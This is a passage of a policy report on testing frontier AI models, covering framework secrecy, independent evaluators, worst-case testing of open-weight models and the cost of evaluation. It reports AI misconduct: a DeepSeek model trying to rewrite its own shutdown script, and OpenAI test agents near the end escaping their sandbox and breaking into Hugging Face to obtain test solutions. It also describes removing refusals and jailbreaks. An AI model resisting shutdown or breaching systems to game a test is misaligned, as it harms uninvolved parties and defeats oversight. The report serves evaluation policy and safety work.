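The other dispute was over whether to publish the framework. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* reported in August that only participating companies would see the details. On 9 September, 28 organisations asked the president to release it, in Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026). They ranged from Americans for Prosperity and the R Street Institute on the right to Public Citizen and the Center for American Progress on the left. They accepted that the government might have to withhold some parts for security, but wanted the standards, requirements and structure made public. They argued that sharing the framework only with the largest companies could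 lead to regulatory capture and disadvantage smaller and open-source labs. Gold (2026), in *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*, found that the administration had generally left those labs out of its discussions.

The letter is right about the process, but the framework's content is weaker evidence of capture. According to Axios, the companies that commented on the draft must withhold their models for up to 30 days, while open-weight developers can publish without asking. This is evidence against the claim that the big labs wrote the framework to hurt open competitors. Closed developers also weren't the only ones lobbying. Staff from Nvidia, whose chief executive champions open models, took part in the August meetings, although no report shows that they influenced the exemption.

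Secrecy could hurt smaller developers in other ways. They can't use the classified benchmark to check their own models before release. If customers start to treat the government's review as a seal of quality, exempt developers can't get that seal. And if the framework later covers open models, companies that saw the drafts will have had months to prepare for rules that open-weight developers are seeing for the first time.

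The lawsuit has produced little so far. Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, sued in early September under the Freedom of Information Act for the framework and the legal authority behind it. The government released 132 pages within about two weeks, but *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) found that officials had redacted almost all of them. According to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, the administration later declined to produce key documents despite an agreement it had made with the nonprofit that month.

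### Closer to the White House

In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report by The Information that the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House. They would report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. About six months earlier, Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross to help manage the centre. A White House official blamed the move on poor coordination with the Commerce Department.

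The Associated Press reported on 8 November that officials at the US centre for AI safety had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to two former government officials who did not want to be named (*Staff at the US center for AI safety*, ABC News, 2026). The centre's acting director was also the head of its parent agency. Its budget was $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's.

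Critics told the Associated Press that politics could now affect findings on cyber attacks and bioweapons, and that the White House might alter or mute results to please the industry. Others thought that closeness to the president could bring the centre more attention and money. Both could happen. A centre with a small budget and no permanent director has little influence to lose, and a president who listens to it could do more about a dangerous model than a commerce official. But with fewer public reports to compare with the government's actions, outsiders would now find it hard to notice a softened finding.

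An institute can be independent of companies and still depend on politicians. A fixed term for the director, a budget set for several years and a duty to publish results by a deadline would each reduce this dependence. Congress could impose all three by law. An executive order could not do so reliably, because a later order could revoke it.

### How Europe wrote its code

The European Union chose people outside government and industry to draft the code of practice for its AI Act. The Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them and reduce serious risks, and the voluntary code explains how they can comply. The European AI Office, part of the European Commission, appointed 13 independent experts as chairs and vice-chairs of four working groups. They began work in the autumn of 2024 with nearly 1,000 participants from companies, universities, civil society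 and governments. The chairs published three drafts for comment before the final version came out in July 2025, about two months late.

The participants did not have equal influence. Developers of general-purpose models had their own workshops with the chairs, and the campaign groups Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl complained in April 2025 that this was privileged access. The workshops had a practical purpose, since only the developers could tell the chairs how a proposed duty would work inside a company. Still, anyone could compare successive public drafts to see what had changed after the companies had spoken. Outsiders cannot make that comparison for the American framework, on which three companies commented in private.

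The code also avoids the problem of fixed lists by not naming benchmarks that a model must pass. A developer that signs the code's chapter on safety and security promises to use state-of-the-art evaluations and, in many cases, to bring in qualified outside evaluators. The AI Office is to review the code at least every two years, which is too slow for a particular test but reasonable for a general duty. The drawback is that the code leaves most of the choice of tests to developers, and regulators have to argue afterwards about whether a test was good enough.

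The code also depends on developers' consent. Meta refused to sign it, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Both are still subject to the Act, so a company that doesn't sign must find another way to show that it complies. Because the Act backs it, the code puts more pressure on reluctant developers than the British or American arrangements do, even though outsiders wrote most of it.

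### Evaluators inside the companies

In the autumn of 2026, two developers gave outside evaluators much deeper access than before. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators*, published on 15 October, announced that six METR staff would have access similar to that of employees. The company compared them to the examiners regulators station in large banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

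OpenAI followed in mid-November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which describes agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

| | Anthropic and METR | OpenAI and four assessors |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Like an employee's, for six people | Within a scope agreed with each |
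| Veto over reports | None | None announced |
| Redactions | Narrow ones | Confidential information |
| Delays | None announced | OpenAI can request them |
| Power to stop a release | None | None |

An outside tester who only sends questions to a finished model can't tell how hard the company tried to bring out the model's abilities, or whether an earlier version behaved worse. Staff embedded in the company may be able to find out. They may also see records of ordinary internal use, which should help them detect models that act differently under test.

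But the comparison with bank examiners makes the arrangement look more independent than it is. Bank examiners work for a regulator with legal powers, and a bank can't choose or dismiss them, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI chose their evaluators. An evaluator that depends on access for its research has a reason to avoid conflict, even when no contract requires it to. METR also works with both companies, which lets it compare them but leaves much of the outside scrutiny of frontier models to one nonprofit.

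Embedded evaluation does not suit most open-weight developers either. A university group with ten staff would struggle to host outside examiners. It also has less need to, since it can give the evaluator the weights before publication to test on the evaluator's own machines. The group would have to trust the evaluator's security, because a leak would amount to an early release. But since the group plans to publish the weights anyway, a leak would harm it far less than it would harm Anthropic.

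In the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse (IAIEC)* (2026), Garcia and Siegel Singh propose a federal clearinghouse that would accredit auditors and assign one to each audit. Companies that opted in would pay fees to finance the system. An auditor would have less to gain from pleasing the company it examined, because that company couldn't choose it again.

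The weak point is that companies opt in, so a developer that disliked its auditor's findings could leave. Accreditation can also become a barrier if only large auditing firms can meet the requirements. Garcia and Siegel Singh argue that recent Supreme Court decisions have made federal agencies less independent, which is one reason they want private auditors to do the testing. But the government would oversee the clearinghouse directly, so the pressure they fear at CAISSI could affect it too. Neutral assignment is still worth adopting, and a regulator could begin by choosing each auditor at random from a short approved list.

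### What to publish and what to hide

There are good reasons to keep the tasks themselves secret. Developers can train on public ones, deliberately or not, as happened with SWE-bench Verified. An attacker could also use a detailed test of weapons knowledge to learn which steps matter most.

Secrecy harms the quality of tests as well as their fairness. If a classified test had as many faulty tasks as that benchmark, only the people who wrote it and the companies that failed it might ever notice, and those companies would also have a reason to dispute sound tasks.

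Most parts of a testing regime don't need the protection that live tasks do:

| Part | Treatment | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Danger level and scope threshold | Publish in words, such as "can break into a network of about 20 machines unaided" | Developers can plan, and attackers learn little |
| Method, computing budget and marking rules | Publish | Others can find errors and repeat the test |
| Sample tasks | Publish a random selection | Small developers can practise |
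| Live tasks | Hide | Protects against training on the answers |
| Results | Publish the score and its uncertainty; withhold details that would help an attack | Shows whether officials act on them |
| Names of those who saw a draft | Publish | Shows who had a head start |

The published sample can also expose a model that has trained on it. Suppose a tester writes 400 questions, publishes a random 200 and hides the rest, so the two halves should be about equally hard. If a model scores 85% on the public half and 70% on the hidden half, the gap is 3.7 standard errors, far more than chance would explain. The regulator would base its decision on the hidden score and ask the developer about the gap.

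This works less well for realistic cyber tests, which have few tasks. With 20 public and 20 hidden tasks, the same gap would be only 1.2 standard errors. A regulator with 40 simulated attacks should probably publish two or three as examples and keep the rest hidden.

The American government has a stronger argument for classifying its cyber benchmarks than for withholding the framework. The benchmarks may draw on weaknesses in real systems or on intelligence agencies' methods. The framework mostly sets out who qualifies, who sees the model, how the government protects it and how long the review takes, and an attacker gains almost nothing from knowing that a review lasts 30 days.

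### Checking for capture

Before a test takes effect, a regulator could publish the draft method and sample tasks for 30 days of public comment, while a small group of vetted reviewers reads the actual test tasks. At least one reviewer should come from an open-weight developer or a university, and reviewers should change regularly. Thirty days is short for a public consultation, but a test for frontier models may be useful for only a year.

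Consultation alone won't produce balance, since a large company can assign ten people to a reply while a nonprofit maintaining an open model may have nobody free. The regulator should therefore also carry out a competition check of its own. It could ask these questions of each new test:

- Which developers saw or commented on the draft, and how long before everyone else?
- Did a developer supply any tasks, and does its own model do unusually well on them?
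- Does marking rely on one developer's model, which may favour models from the same developer, as in *Agent Island*?
- Can a developer without a secure facility or a cleared employee take the test?
- Would a cheaper version lead to the same decisions about past models?

The last question is the most useful because the regulator can answer it with data. If every earlier model would have had the same pass or fail result on 50 questions as on the full 5,000, the extra questions mainly add expense. If a dangerous model would have passed the shorter test, the regulator can show that the burden of the longer one is justified.

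However, a competition check must not become a way to weaken tests. If only one company's model fails a test, the test may be biased, or that model may be the only dangerous one. The regulator should change a task when it finds a fault in the task, not simply because a company, large or small, has failed.

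## Testing a model whose weights will be published

Testing an open-weight model as shipped understates the risk. People who download the model can leave out its filters, train away its refusals and add new skills, and the developer can't see them do it. For a closed model, the shipped version is the natural one to test, because customers will use it with the filters and refusals in place.

Modified copies of published models are common. Özcan and colleagues report that after OpenAI published gpt-oss, hundreds of copies appeared with refusals removed. A developer also cannot recall a faulty model once its weights are published. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI releases. When an April 2025 update made GPT-4o flatter users excessively and encourage self-harm, OpenAI restored the previous version. It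 cannot do this with the larger gpt-oss model, which people were downloading more than three million times a month.

To estimate the risk of publishing a model, a tester would work through five steps:

1. Measure what the model can do when it doesn't refuse.
2. Train a copy for the dangerous task, with the money and skill of a serious attacker, and measure again.
3. Find out how much effort it takes to undo any protection inside the weights.
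4. Compare the results with open models that people can already download.
5. If the results allow a release, widen access in stages and publish the weights last.

### Testing without refusals

A low test score doesn't show whether a model is unable to answer or refuses to. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI gave gpt-oss a set of written questions about creating biological threats. The released model scored zero because it refused to answer, while human experts score about 20%. A copy that the researchers had trained to stop refusing and to do better at biology scored higher than the experts.

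Filters on a developer's servers can hide other behaviour too. The Chinese safety organisation Concordia AI tested whether a DeepSeek model would try to rewrite its own shutdown script. According to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026), it tried to 12% of the time with DeepSeek's filters on and 40% of the time without them. Testing only the hosted service would have shown less than a third of the rate for the downloaded model. According to 程 (2026), in *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源*, DeepSeek commissioned the evaluation itself, which makes such an unflattering result easier to believe.

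### The evaluations of GLM-5.2

The Next Web reports that GLM-5.2 refused nothing in SaferAI's tests of hacking and dual-use biology (knowledge that can serve medicine or weapons), and that it was only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 in ability. The estimated gap in hacking ability is more reliable for GPT-5.5, because Opus 4.7's refusals left its hacking test unfinished. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI concluded that "The frontier of capability is not the frontier of risk", since a slightly weaker model that helps everyone can be more dangerous than a stronger one that refuses.

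GLM-5.2's refusals seem to depend more on the stated purpose of a request than on the work itself. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the model refused most of 30 openly malicious hacking requests, even when CAISI added a public jailbreak. CAISI also gave it ten tasks that involved building working attacks on known software flaws, with no malicious purpose stated. It never refused, although each task could run to 300 turns.

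CAISI measured ability separately, using two tests. ExploitBench tests whether a model can turn 41 known flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine, into working attacks, with credit for each stage reached. The other test is a set of difficult hacking puzzles.

| Model | ExploitBench | Hacking puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 21.4% | 39.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 38.1% | 48.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 40.7% | 70.5% |
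| Claude Mythos Preview | 57.2% | 65.6% |

The US models had their outer safeguards off for these tests, while GLM-5.2 kept its built-in refusals. Since it didn't refuse to build attacks, those refusals probably had little effect on its ExploitBench score. But CAISI did not test a copy with the refusals removed, and it describes its safeguard results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model. The scores also don't measure how much further training in hacking would improve GLM-5.2.

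### OpenAI's worst-case study

OpenAI's study of gpt-oss, published in August 2025, was the first large attempt to measure how much capability an attacker could add to a model through training. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) addresses whether attackers could train the model to "High" capability, the level at which a model significantly increases existing risks of severe harm. It also addresses whether releasing the model would significantly advance what open models can do in biology.

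Wallace and colleagues assumed an attacker with technical skill, a strong training system and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but who could not build a model like gpt-oss from scratch. To imitate this attacker, they trained one copy of gpt-oss to stop refusing, which brought refusals close to zero without reducing its general ability. They trained other copies in biology, with access to a web browser, and in hacking, on 264 practice puzzles. They left out self-improvement, the third danger OpenAI tracks, because the model was not close to OpenAI's High level in that area.

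The researchers compared the results with those of three open models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking) and OpenAI's closed o3. For the biology tests, they used a version of o3 that doesn't refuse requests, to approximate what attackers might get from a closed model by jailbreaking it or splitting a dangerous request into harmless-looking parts.

| Test | Retrained gpt-oss against o3 | Retrained gpt-oss against open models |
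|---|---|---|
| Unwritten laboratory knowledge | One point higher | About level with Kimi K2 |
| Errors in laboratory protocols | Lower | Slightly above DeepSeek R1 |
| Written questions on biological threats | Lower | No clear difference |
| Troubleshooting unpublished protocols | Lower | Significantly higher |
| Four tests by the nonprofit SecureBio | About level | 3–5 points above DeepSeek R1 with a browser |
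| Professional-level hacking puzzles | Lower | Not compared |
| Attacks on five simulated networks | Both 0% without hints | Not compared |

OpenAI had judged o3 to be below High, and its Safety Advisory Group concluded that even the retrained copies of gpt-oss did not reach that level. Wallace and colleagues also found that the release might add slightly to the biological capabilities that open models already offered, but would not advance them significantly.

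The comparison probably overstates the danger of gpt-oss relative to other open models, because the researchers did not retrain those models in the same way. Their estimate of its absolute ability is more likely to be too low. The training sets were small, the tools were basic, and none of the hacking examples involved real flaws that were still unknown to the software's makers. The researchers also didn't try training the model on the hazardous documents that OpenAI had filtered out of its original training data. Attackers have no deadline and can go beyond these limits with better tools than existed in 2025.

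The hacking result is the least likely to hold for newer models. Extra training raised gpt-oss's score on professional-level hacking puzzles by less than the margin of error, mainly because the model failed for general reasons, such as stopping too soon or wasting time on slow commands. By July 2026, Kimi K3 could complete a 32-step attack on a simulated network, so a regulator can't assume that training Kimi K3 in hacking would improve it as little.

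The number of attempts an attacker can make also matters. Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per puzzle to solve 75% of the professional-level set. That many attempts would be practical for someone searching downloaded code for flaws, but would probably set off alarms on a live system.

The answer depends on which attacker the tester assumes. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) proposes working out who might misuse an open-weight model before its release. A regulator could go further and specify the attackers in advance, say one with $10,000 and one with $1 million, so that a developer can't choose a conveniently weak one.

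### What later releases reported

Few developers followed OpenAI's example. Casper and colleagues read the reports on ten of the most downloaded open models of 2025, each from a different developer. Six reports mentioned selecting training data for safety. Only OpenAI reported testing a modified model, and none mentioned a staged release or training the model to resist modification. Developers may have done such work without describing it, but regulators can't rely on unreported work.

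Reporting in 2026 has been uneven:

| Release | What the developer reported |
|---|---|
| GLM-5.2, June | No results for hacking ability or safeguards |
| GLM-5.3, August | Scores on two hacking benchmarks, and two weeks of testing with security partners before the weights came out |
| Apertus 1.5, October | Tests of hacking ability by a security company and a Swiss defence institute, and early access for a government laboratory |
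| Beam, November | Comparison with 12 open models, and tests before release by the companies Gray Swan and Irregular |

*Apertus 1.5* (2026) describes the latest version of Switzerland's national model. Its outside testers were Orange Cyberdefense Switzerland, the Swiss Cyber-Defence Campus and the Spiez Laboratory, part of the government's civil protection office. Even a public project can therefore get expert testing before releasing its model, at least where public bodies are willing to help. But outside testers can estimate the worst case only if the developer lets them retrain the model.

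### Protections inside the weights

A downloaded model can be run without the developer's server filters, so its only lasting protections are those built into the weights. One approach is to train a finished model to "unlearn" dangerous knowledge or to resist later modification. Inventors of these methods often report that their defences withstand thousands or tens of thousands of harmful training examples. Casper and colleagues report that when other researchers attacked the defences, the best withstood only several hundred training steps. A step can use many examples, so the two figures may be closer than they look, but independent attackers have repeatedly broken defences that looked strong in their inventors' tests.

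Even a defence that survives thousands of steps may delay an attacker by only minutes and cost them only tens of dollars. That might discourage a casual user but would not stop a determined group. An attacker with the million-dollar budget in OpenAI's study could afford 20,000 runs at $50 each.

Filtering the training data looks more promising because the model never learns the dangerous material. In 2025 Kyle O'Brien and his colleagues filtered out material related to biological threats, using less than 1% of the computing power needed to train the model. The model still lacked the filtered knowledge after thousands of steps of further training. However, the filter also removed many harmless documents, and the model could still answer questions about biological threats when someone gave it a textbook or paper containing the answer. Testers should therefore try a filtered model with search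 tools and reference material as well as on its own.

OpenAI's filtering of gpt-oss's training data achieved much less. The company removed hazardous content and roughly halved the text from several biology datasets. Yet gpt-oss did about as well in biology as o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability whose biology data OpenAI had not cut. Halving a dataset may leave enough text for a model to learn the subject.

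Casper and colleagues conclude that filtering works best when it covers a whole field of science and less well for narrow topics or for tendencies such as refusing harmful requests. Nobody yet knows how well it would work for hacking, where attackers and defenders need mostly the same knowledge.

A tester could express the strength of a protection as the share of the missing ability that an attacker recovers for a given sum:

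recovered share = (m − r) / (u − r)

The share of the missing ability that an attacker recovers is (m − r) / (u − r), where r is the released model's score on a dangerous task, m is its score after modification, and u is the score of a similar model without the protection. Suppose the released model scores 20%, the unprotected one 60%, and a modified copy 50% after $1,000 of training. The attacker has then recovered 75% of the missing ability. If the attacker had recovered only 5% after $100,000 of training, the protection would have some value. The developer may have to train an unprotected model specially for this comparison.

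### Comparing with models already available

The fourth step estimates marginal risk. Whether that estimate should decide if a model passes is a separate question. In practice, it is hard to compare the new model fairly with older ones. If a tester retrains only the new model, it will seem to add more danger than it does. Retraining none of the models shows only how they compare as released.

*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) shows how much a risk rating depends on what a model is compared with. Beam, the first open-weight model from the company Reflection, scored 48.5% on 200 questions about routine laboratory biology. Expert biologists who answered questions in their own specialities had a median score below 33%. But Beam came eighth among 13 open models, and Reflection rates its biological risk as "Limited", meaning that it makes no material difference compared with similar open-weight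 models. That rating may be reasonable for a test of routine knowledge, which doesn't show that a model could help make a weapon. But a regulator can't learn much from it about whether the models that scored higher were safe to publish.

On three of its four biology knowledge tests, Reflection counted refusals as wrong answers. It trained Beam to refuse harmful requests, and reports that the model refused or redirected 88.9% of them in a separate test. If Beam also refused some of the biology questions, its scores would understate what a copy modified to stop refusing could do.

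DeepSeek announced a more elaborate scheme on 3 December 2026. It places each model in one of three tiers, separately for hacking, chemical and biological weapons, harmful manipulation, and loss of control:

| Tier | Ability in that area | Condition for publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open model | Standard procedure |
| L2 | At least equal to the strongest open model, but below the leading closed ones | Analysis of how close the model is to a "red line", measures to reduce the risk, and approval by an ethics committee |
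| L3 | At least equal to the leading closed models | A documented safety margin below the red line, and committee approval |

Separate tiers for each area are sensible, because a model that is average overall may be the best open model at hacking. Approval to run a model on DeepSeek's own website doesn't count as approval to publish its weights. 刘 (2026) reports in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* that every model the company plans to publish must be tested in all four areas without the server's filters. The model may still refuse requests in these tests because refusals are trained into its weights, so its tier should also depend on what it can do after further training.

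The boundary between L2 and L3 is hard to measure because DeepSeek has to test closed models through their public services, where filters and refusals lower their scores, as SaferAI found with Opus 4.7. Those lower scores would place some DeepSeek models in L3 too early, which errs on the side of caution. The L1 tier errs the other way because its baseline rises with each new open model.

DeepSeek relies on expert judgement instead of numerical limits, and has not promised to publish its full analyses of safety margins. The committee's members come from the company's departments, though the committee can invite outside experts. However, the policy requires the teams that test models to be independent of those that release them, and each new model must come with a statement of the risks evaluated and the reasons for publishing it.

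### Releasing in stages

Opening access gradually lets a developer learn more about a model before giving up control of it. Z.ai did this with GLM-5.3. On 14 August 2026 it said it would hold back the weights for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws, as Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports. During that time it worked with vetted security partners, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, and then published the weights under a permissive licence.

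The delay gave those partners a short head start but did not produce strong safeguards. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple techniques got past the model's protections in 64% to 100% of simulated tests. The same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic, which published the work, competes with Z.ai, but anyone can download GLM-5.3 and check the figures for that model.

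Two weeks was also too short for some outside testing. CAISI published its assessment of GLM-5.3 on 17 September, about three weeks after the weights were due out. Anthropic, by contrast, gave its Mythos Preview model only to selected defenders. They found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software in the roughly five months before models like GLM-5.3 arrived. A regulator could set a minimum period for models with dangerous abilities, long enough for an outside team to retrain the model and for software companies to fix the worst flaws it finds.

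The simplest sequence is for the developer to offer the model through its own servers, then give the weights to vetted testers, and finally publish them. While the model is available only through its servers, the developer could also let customers train their own versions and watch what they try to add. Other ideas are less ready. A developer could run part of the model on its own servers and give users the rest, but researchers don't know how easily an attacker could reconstruct the missing part. Encryption can let people use a model without reading its weights, but it is practical only for models with tens of millions of parameters, and GLM-5.3 has 320 billion.

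### Missing tools

Casper and colleagues list 16 unsolved technical problems, which affect every stage from choosing the training data to tracing copies after release:

| Stage | Unsolved problems |
|---|---|
| Training data | Which dangers filtering can prevent; how to filter across languages, media and model sizes; whether dangerous abilities can emerge from harmless data |
| Resistant training | How to make unlearning last; how to change a model's beliefs without side effects; how to stop it using harmful information it looks up |
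| Tests under modification | How to build common benchmarks; which modifications to include; which attacks and defences matter most; how to test thousands of models |
| Staged release | How to protect the part of a model that stays on the server; how to make split models fast and cheap enough; whether special hardware or encryption is practical |
| Tracing | How to mark models so that the mark survives changes; how to work out which model a copy came from; how to prove how a developer trained a model |

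The four problems with testing modified models matter most for release decisions. In most studies, researchers retrain the model, but people can also merge it with another one, compress it or remove parts of it. A protection that survives one change may fail under another. Nobody can test every combination, and researchers don't yet know which ones they can safely leave out. A regulator that required tests against only one kind of attack would encourage developers to build defences against that attack alone.

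If a developer says it filtered all material on dangerous viruses out of its training data, an outsider can't easily check this without seeing the data, which runs to trillions of words. Cryptographic methods could in principle prove how the developer trained the model while keeping the data private, but they need far too much computing power for a model trained on that much text. For now, the regulator would have to inspect the data or judge the filter by the finished model's behaviour.

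After release, thousands of modified copies may circulate, some with abilities the original lacked. Current methods for tracing their origins work poorly on copies that combine several models, and don't scale to the number of uploads on a site like Hugging Face. A regulator who finds a dangerous copy may therefore not know which release it came from or whether the original tests missed something.

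### What testers gain from open weights

Publishing a model's weights also makes testing easier, because outsiders can test the model without the developer's permission, as they did with GLM-5.2. Z.ai published no hacking results, safeguard results or safety framework for the model. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that the security companies Graphistry and Semgrep had both tested it within about a week of its release. Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* describes tests of a copy on Irregular's own machines, ranging from small technical tasks to open-ended searches for flaws in real software.

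The results also differed by skill. Graphistry and Semgrep found that GLM-5.2 matched leading US models at investigating attacks and finding vulnerabilities, while CAISI found it well behind them at turning vulnerabilities into working attacks. A single evaluation chosen by the developer might have covered only one of these skills.

Published weights also make tests easier to replicate. CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2, ran it on its own servers, and checked its setup by reproducing Z.ai's reported scores on two science and mathematics tests. Another laboratory can run the same weights years later, whereas outsiders who want to test a closed model without its outer safeguards need the company's help. Access like METR's at Anthropic provides some of the same benefits, but only to evaluators the company selects.

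Publishing a model's weights doesn't guarantee that it will be tested well. Casper and colleagues note that some major open-weight developers offer no legal protection to researchers who test their safeguards in good faith, and even put legal or technical obstacles in their way. Testers with free access to the weights also may not publish their methods.

The benefits extend to defence. The Next Web reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help protect itself during a breach that involved OpenAI. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that systems which stop one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos considers this overstated, because a hospital can't change tactics in a week the way a criminal group can. Both could be right about different defenders, since a technology company with its own security staff can use a new model at once, while a hospital may need months to install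 a fix written by someone else.

Most of these benefits arrive only after publication, when a worst-case test can no longer prevent anything. A developer can get some of them earlier by giving several independent laboratories the weights, permission to retrain the model and the right to publish their findings. A regulator could make this a condition of release for models with dangerous abilities. Under such a rule, much of the scrutiny that GLM-5.2 received would have come while Z.ai could still act on it.

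## Working out what testing costs and who bears it

Developers rarely publish what they spend on testing a model before release. A regulator has to estimate the total from separate and often incomplete figures for computing time, staff, trials with people, secure test environments, paperwork and delay.

### Computing time

Written questions are cheap to run, but agent benchmarks are expensive because the model works through many steps with tools and can use millions of tokens on a single task. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) collects published prices. For the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a public comparison of AI agents, running nine models once on nine benchmarks cost about $40,000, or about $4,400 per model. One evaluation on PaperBench, which tests whether a model can reproduce the results of 20 research papers, costs about $9,500.

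One run is often not enough because agents perform inconsistently. On a customer-service benchmark, an agent succeeded on 60% of tasks in a single run but only 25% when it had to succeed on the same task eight times. Running every test eight times would raise the leaderboard's cost to about $320,000, or $36,000 per model. Shortening the tests helps less than it does with written questions, which researchers can cut by a factor of 100 or more and still get nearly the same ranking. For agent benchmarks, they have managed a factor of only 2 to 3.5.

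The setup affects the cost of testing as much as the number of runs does. On a web-browsing benchmark, one agent cost $1,577 and got 40% of the tasks right, while another cost $171 and got 42%. A regulator that prescribes a setup therefore determines much of the cost.

Safety tests need more computing time than ordinary benchmarks because testers want to know the most a model can do. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that about 8% of its narrow cyber tasks were solved only when models could use at least 10 million tokens. No model finished The Last Ones, the simulated network attack, with a budget below 30 million tokens. When AISI raised the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens per task, the maximum cost of an attempt rose twentyfold, and the length of task that the best models could complete 80% of the time rose from about 2 hours to 14.

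Suppose a million tokens costs $1. An attempt that uses 50 million tokens then costs $50. A tester needs about 300 failures in a row to show that a model's success rate on a task is below 1%, which would cost $15,000 for that one task. Some of the longest tests now use up to a billion tokens per attempt, which would raise the cost to $300,000.

Open-weight models are often cheaper to run. *Risky-Bench* (2026), a safety benchmark for AI agents, ran each model through about 1,000 tasks and estimated the cost at $50 for DeepSeek-V3.2 and $500 for Claude Haiku 4.5. The Claude figure looks too low, since the paper's prices and token counts give about $1,050.

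Published testing costs usually cover little beyond use of the model. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026), a study of AI agents that attack and defend computer systems, includes the cost of tokens and paid data lookups but leaves out servers, storage and analysts' time reviewing results.

### Staff and outside experts

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that its roughly 1,000 runs per model should take about a day, but the whole process takes at least one to two weeks because equipment fails, tasks need repair, and several people check suspicious runs for cheating. For an open-weight model, METR also has to find a hosting company that runs the model correctly and keeps no record of the private tasks. Its staff can't cover every important release, and the recent models it lists as unmeasured include GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7.

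Writing new tasks can be very cheap or very expensive. AI agents wrote the tasks for *SecProbe*, a security benchmark that adapts to the model. *SecProbe* (2026) puts the cost at about $0.64 per task, or $226 for 353 tasks. Running nine models once on all of them, with two sets of agent software, would cost about $5,000.

The hardest cyber tests need serious software flaws that nobody has published, and AI can't yet supply these cheaply. A client asked EquiStamp, a testing company run by Chris Canal, for a harder version of a popular benchmark in which models would have to find and exploit such flaws. Canal told Axios (*The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*) that to do this responsibly he would have to buy the flaws for $50,000 to $100,000 each, bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments. At those prices, a test with 41 flaws, the number of tasks in ExploitBench, would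 cost about $2 million to $4 million before anyone ran a model on it. Each flaw would also become much less useful as a test once the software's maker fixed it.

### Trials with people

Between June and August 2025, Roberts-Gaal, Righetti, Torres and colleagues (2026) ran a randomised trial to test whether AI helps beginners do laboratory biology. They gave some of the 153 participants access to language models and the rest only the internet. The models helped with some steps but did not significantly increase the number of people who completed all the core tasks.

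The trial cost $1.9 million, or about $12,400 per participant, and took four people more than a year, according to METR (2026). One such trial would use almost a fifth of the US government testing centre's annual budget of $10 million. But building a biology benchmark can cost as much. METR puts LAB-Bench at $2.9 million and the Virology Capabilities Test at an estimated $0.4 million, and considers finding skilled staff a bigger obstacle than money.

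Most of a trial's cost is fixed, so testing another model is fairly easy once the participants are there. Timing is more difficult, since companies launched four new frontier models while this trial was running. METR's article proposes a trial about every six months, with benchmarks to cover the releases in between, but acknowledges that this works only if a developer can tighten a model's safeguards after a bad result. An open-weight developer can't do that, so it would have to wait for a trial or rely on one that used older models.

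### The breach of Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was measuring how well several of its models could attack software, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research model that the company never meant to release. OpenAI (2026) explains that it had reduced the models' refusals and left off its usual filters to see their full ability. The test machines had no direct internet access but could install software through an internal service connected to the internet. The models found a previously unknown flaw in that service and used it to get online. They inferred that Hugging Face might hold solutions to the test, and broke into its systems to get them.

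Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that the agents carried out tens of thousands of actions over a weekend. Hugging Face had to contain the intrusion and work out what had happened, so part of the burden of OpenAI's test fell on a company that wasn't involved in it.

The test contributed to the breach. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of the company's models, and that these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on a message board they had improvised. Some may have been impossible. An impossible task in an ordinary benchmark only distorts the score, but here it gave persistent agents a reason to look for answers elsewhere, so checking that every task has a solution is also a security expense.

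OpenAI had not run its monitors, which search a model's reasoning for signs of trouble, on these tests. It now requires them for every test that gives tools to a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that the monitors use roughly 20% as much computing power as the models they monitor. At that rate, monitoring a $36,000 set of benchmarks would cost only about $7,000.

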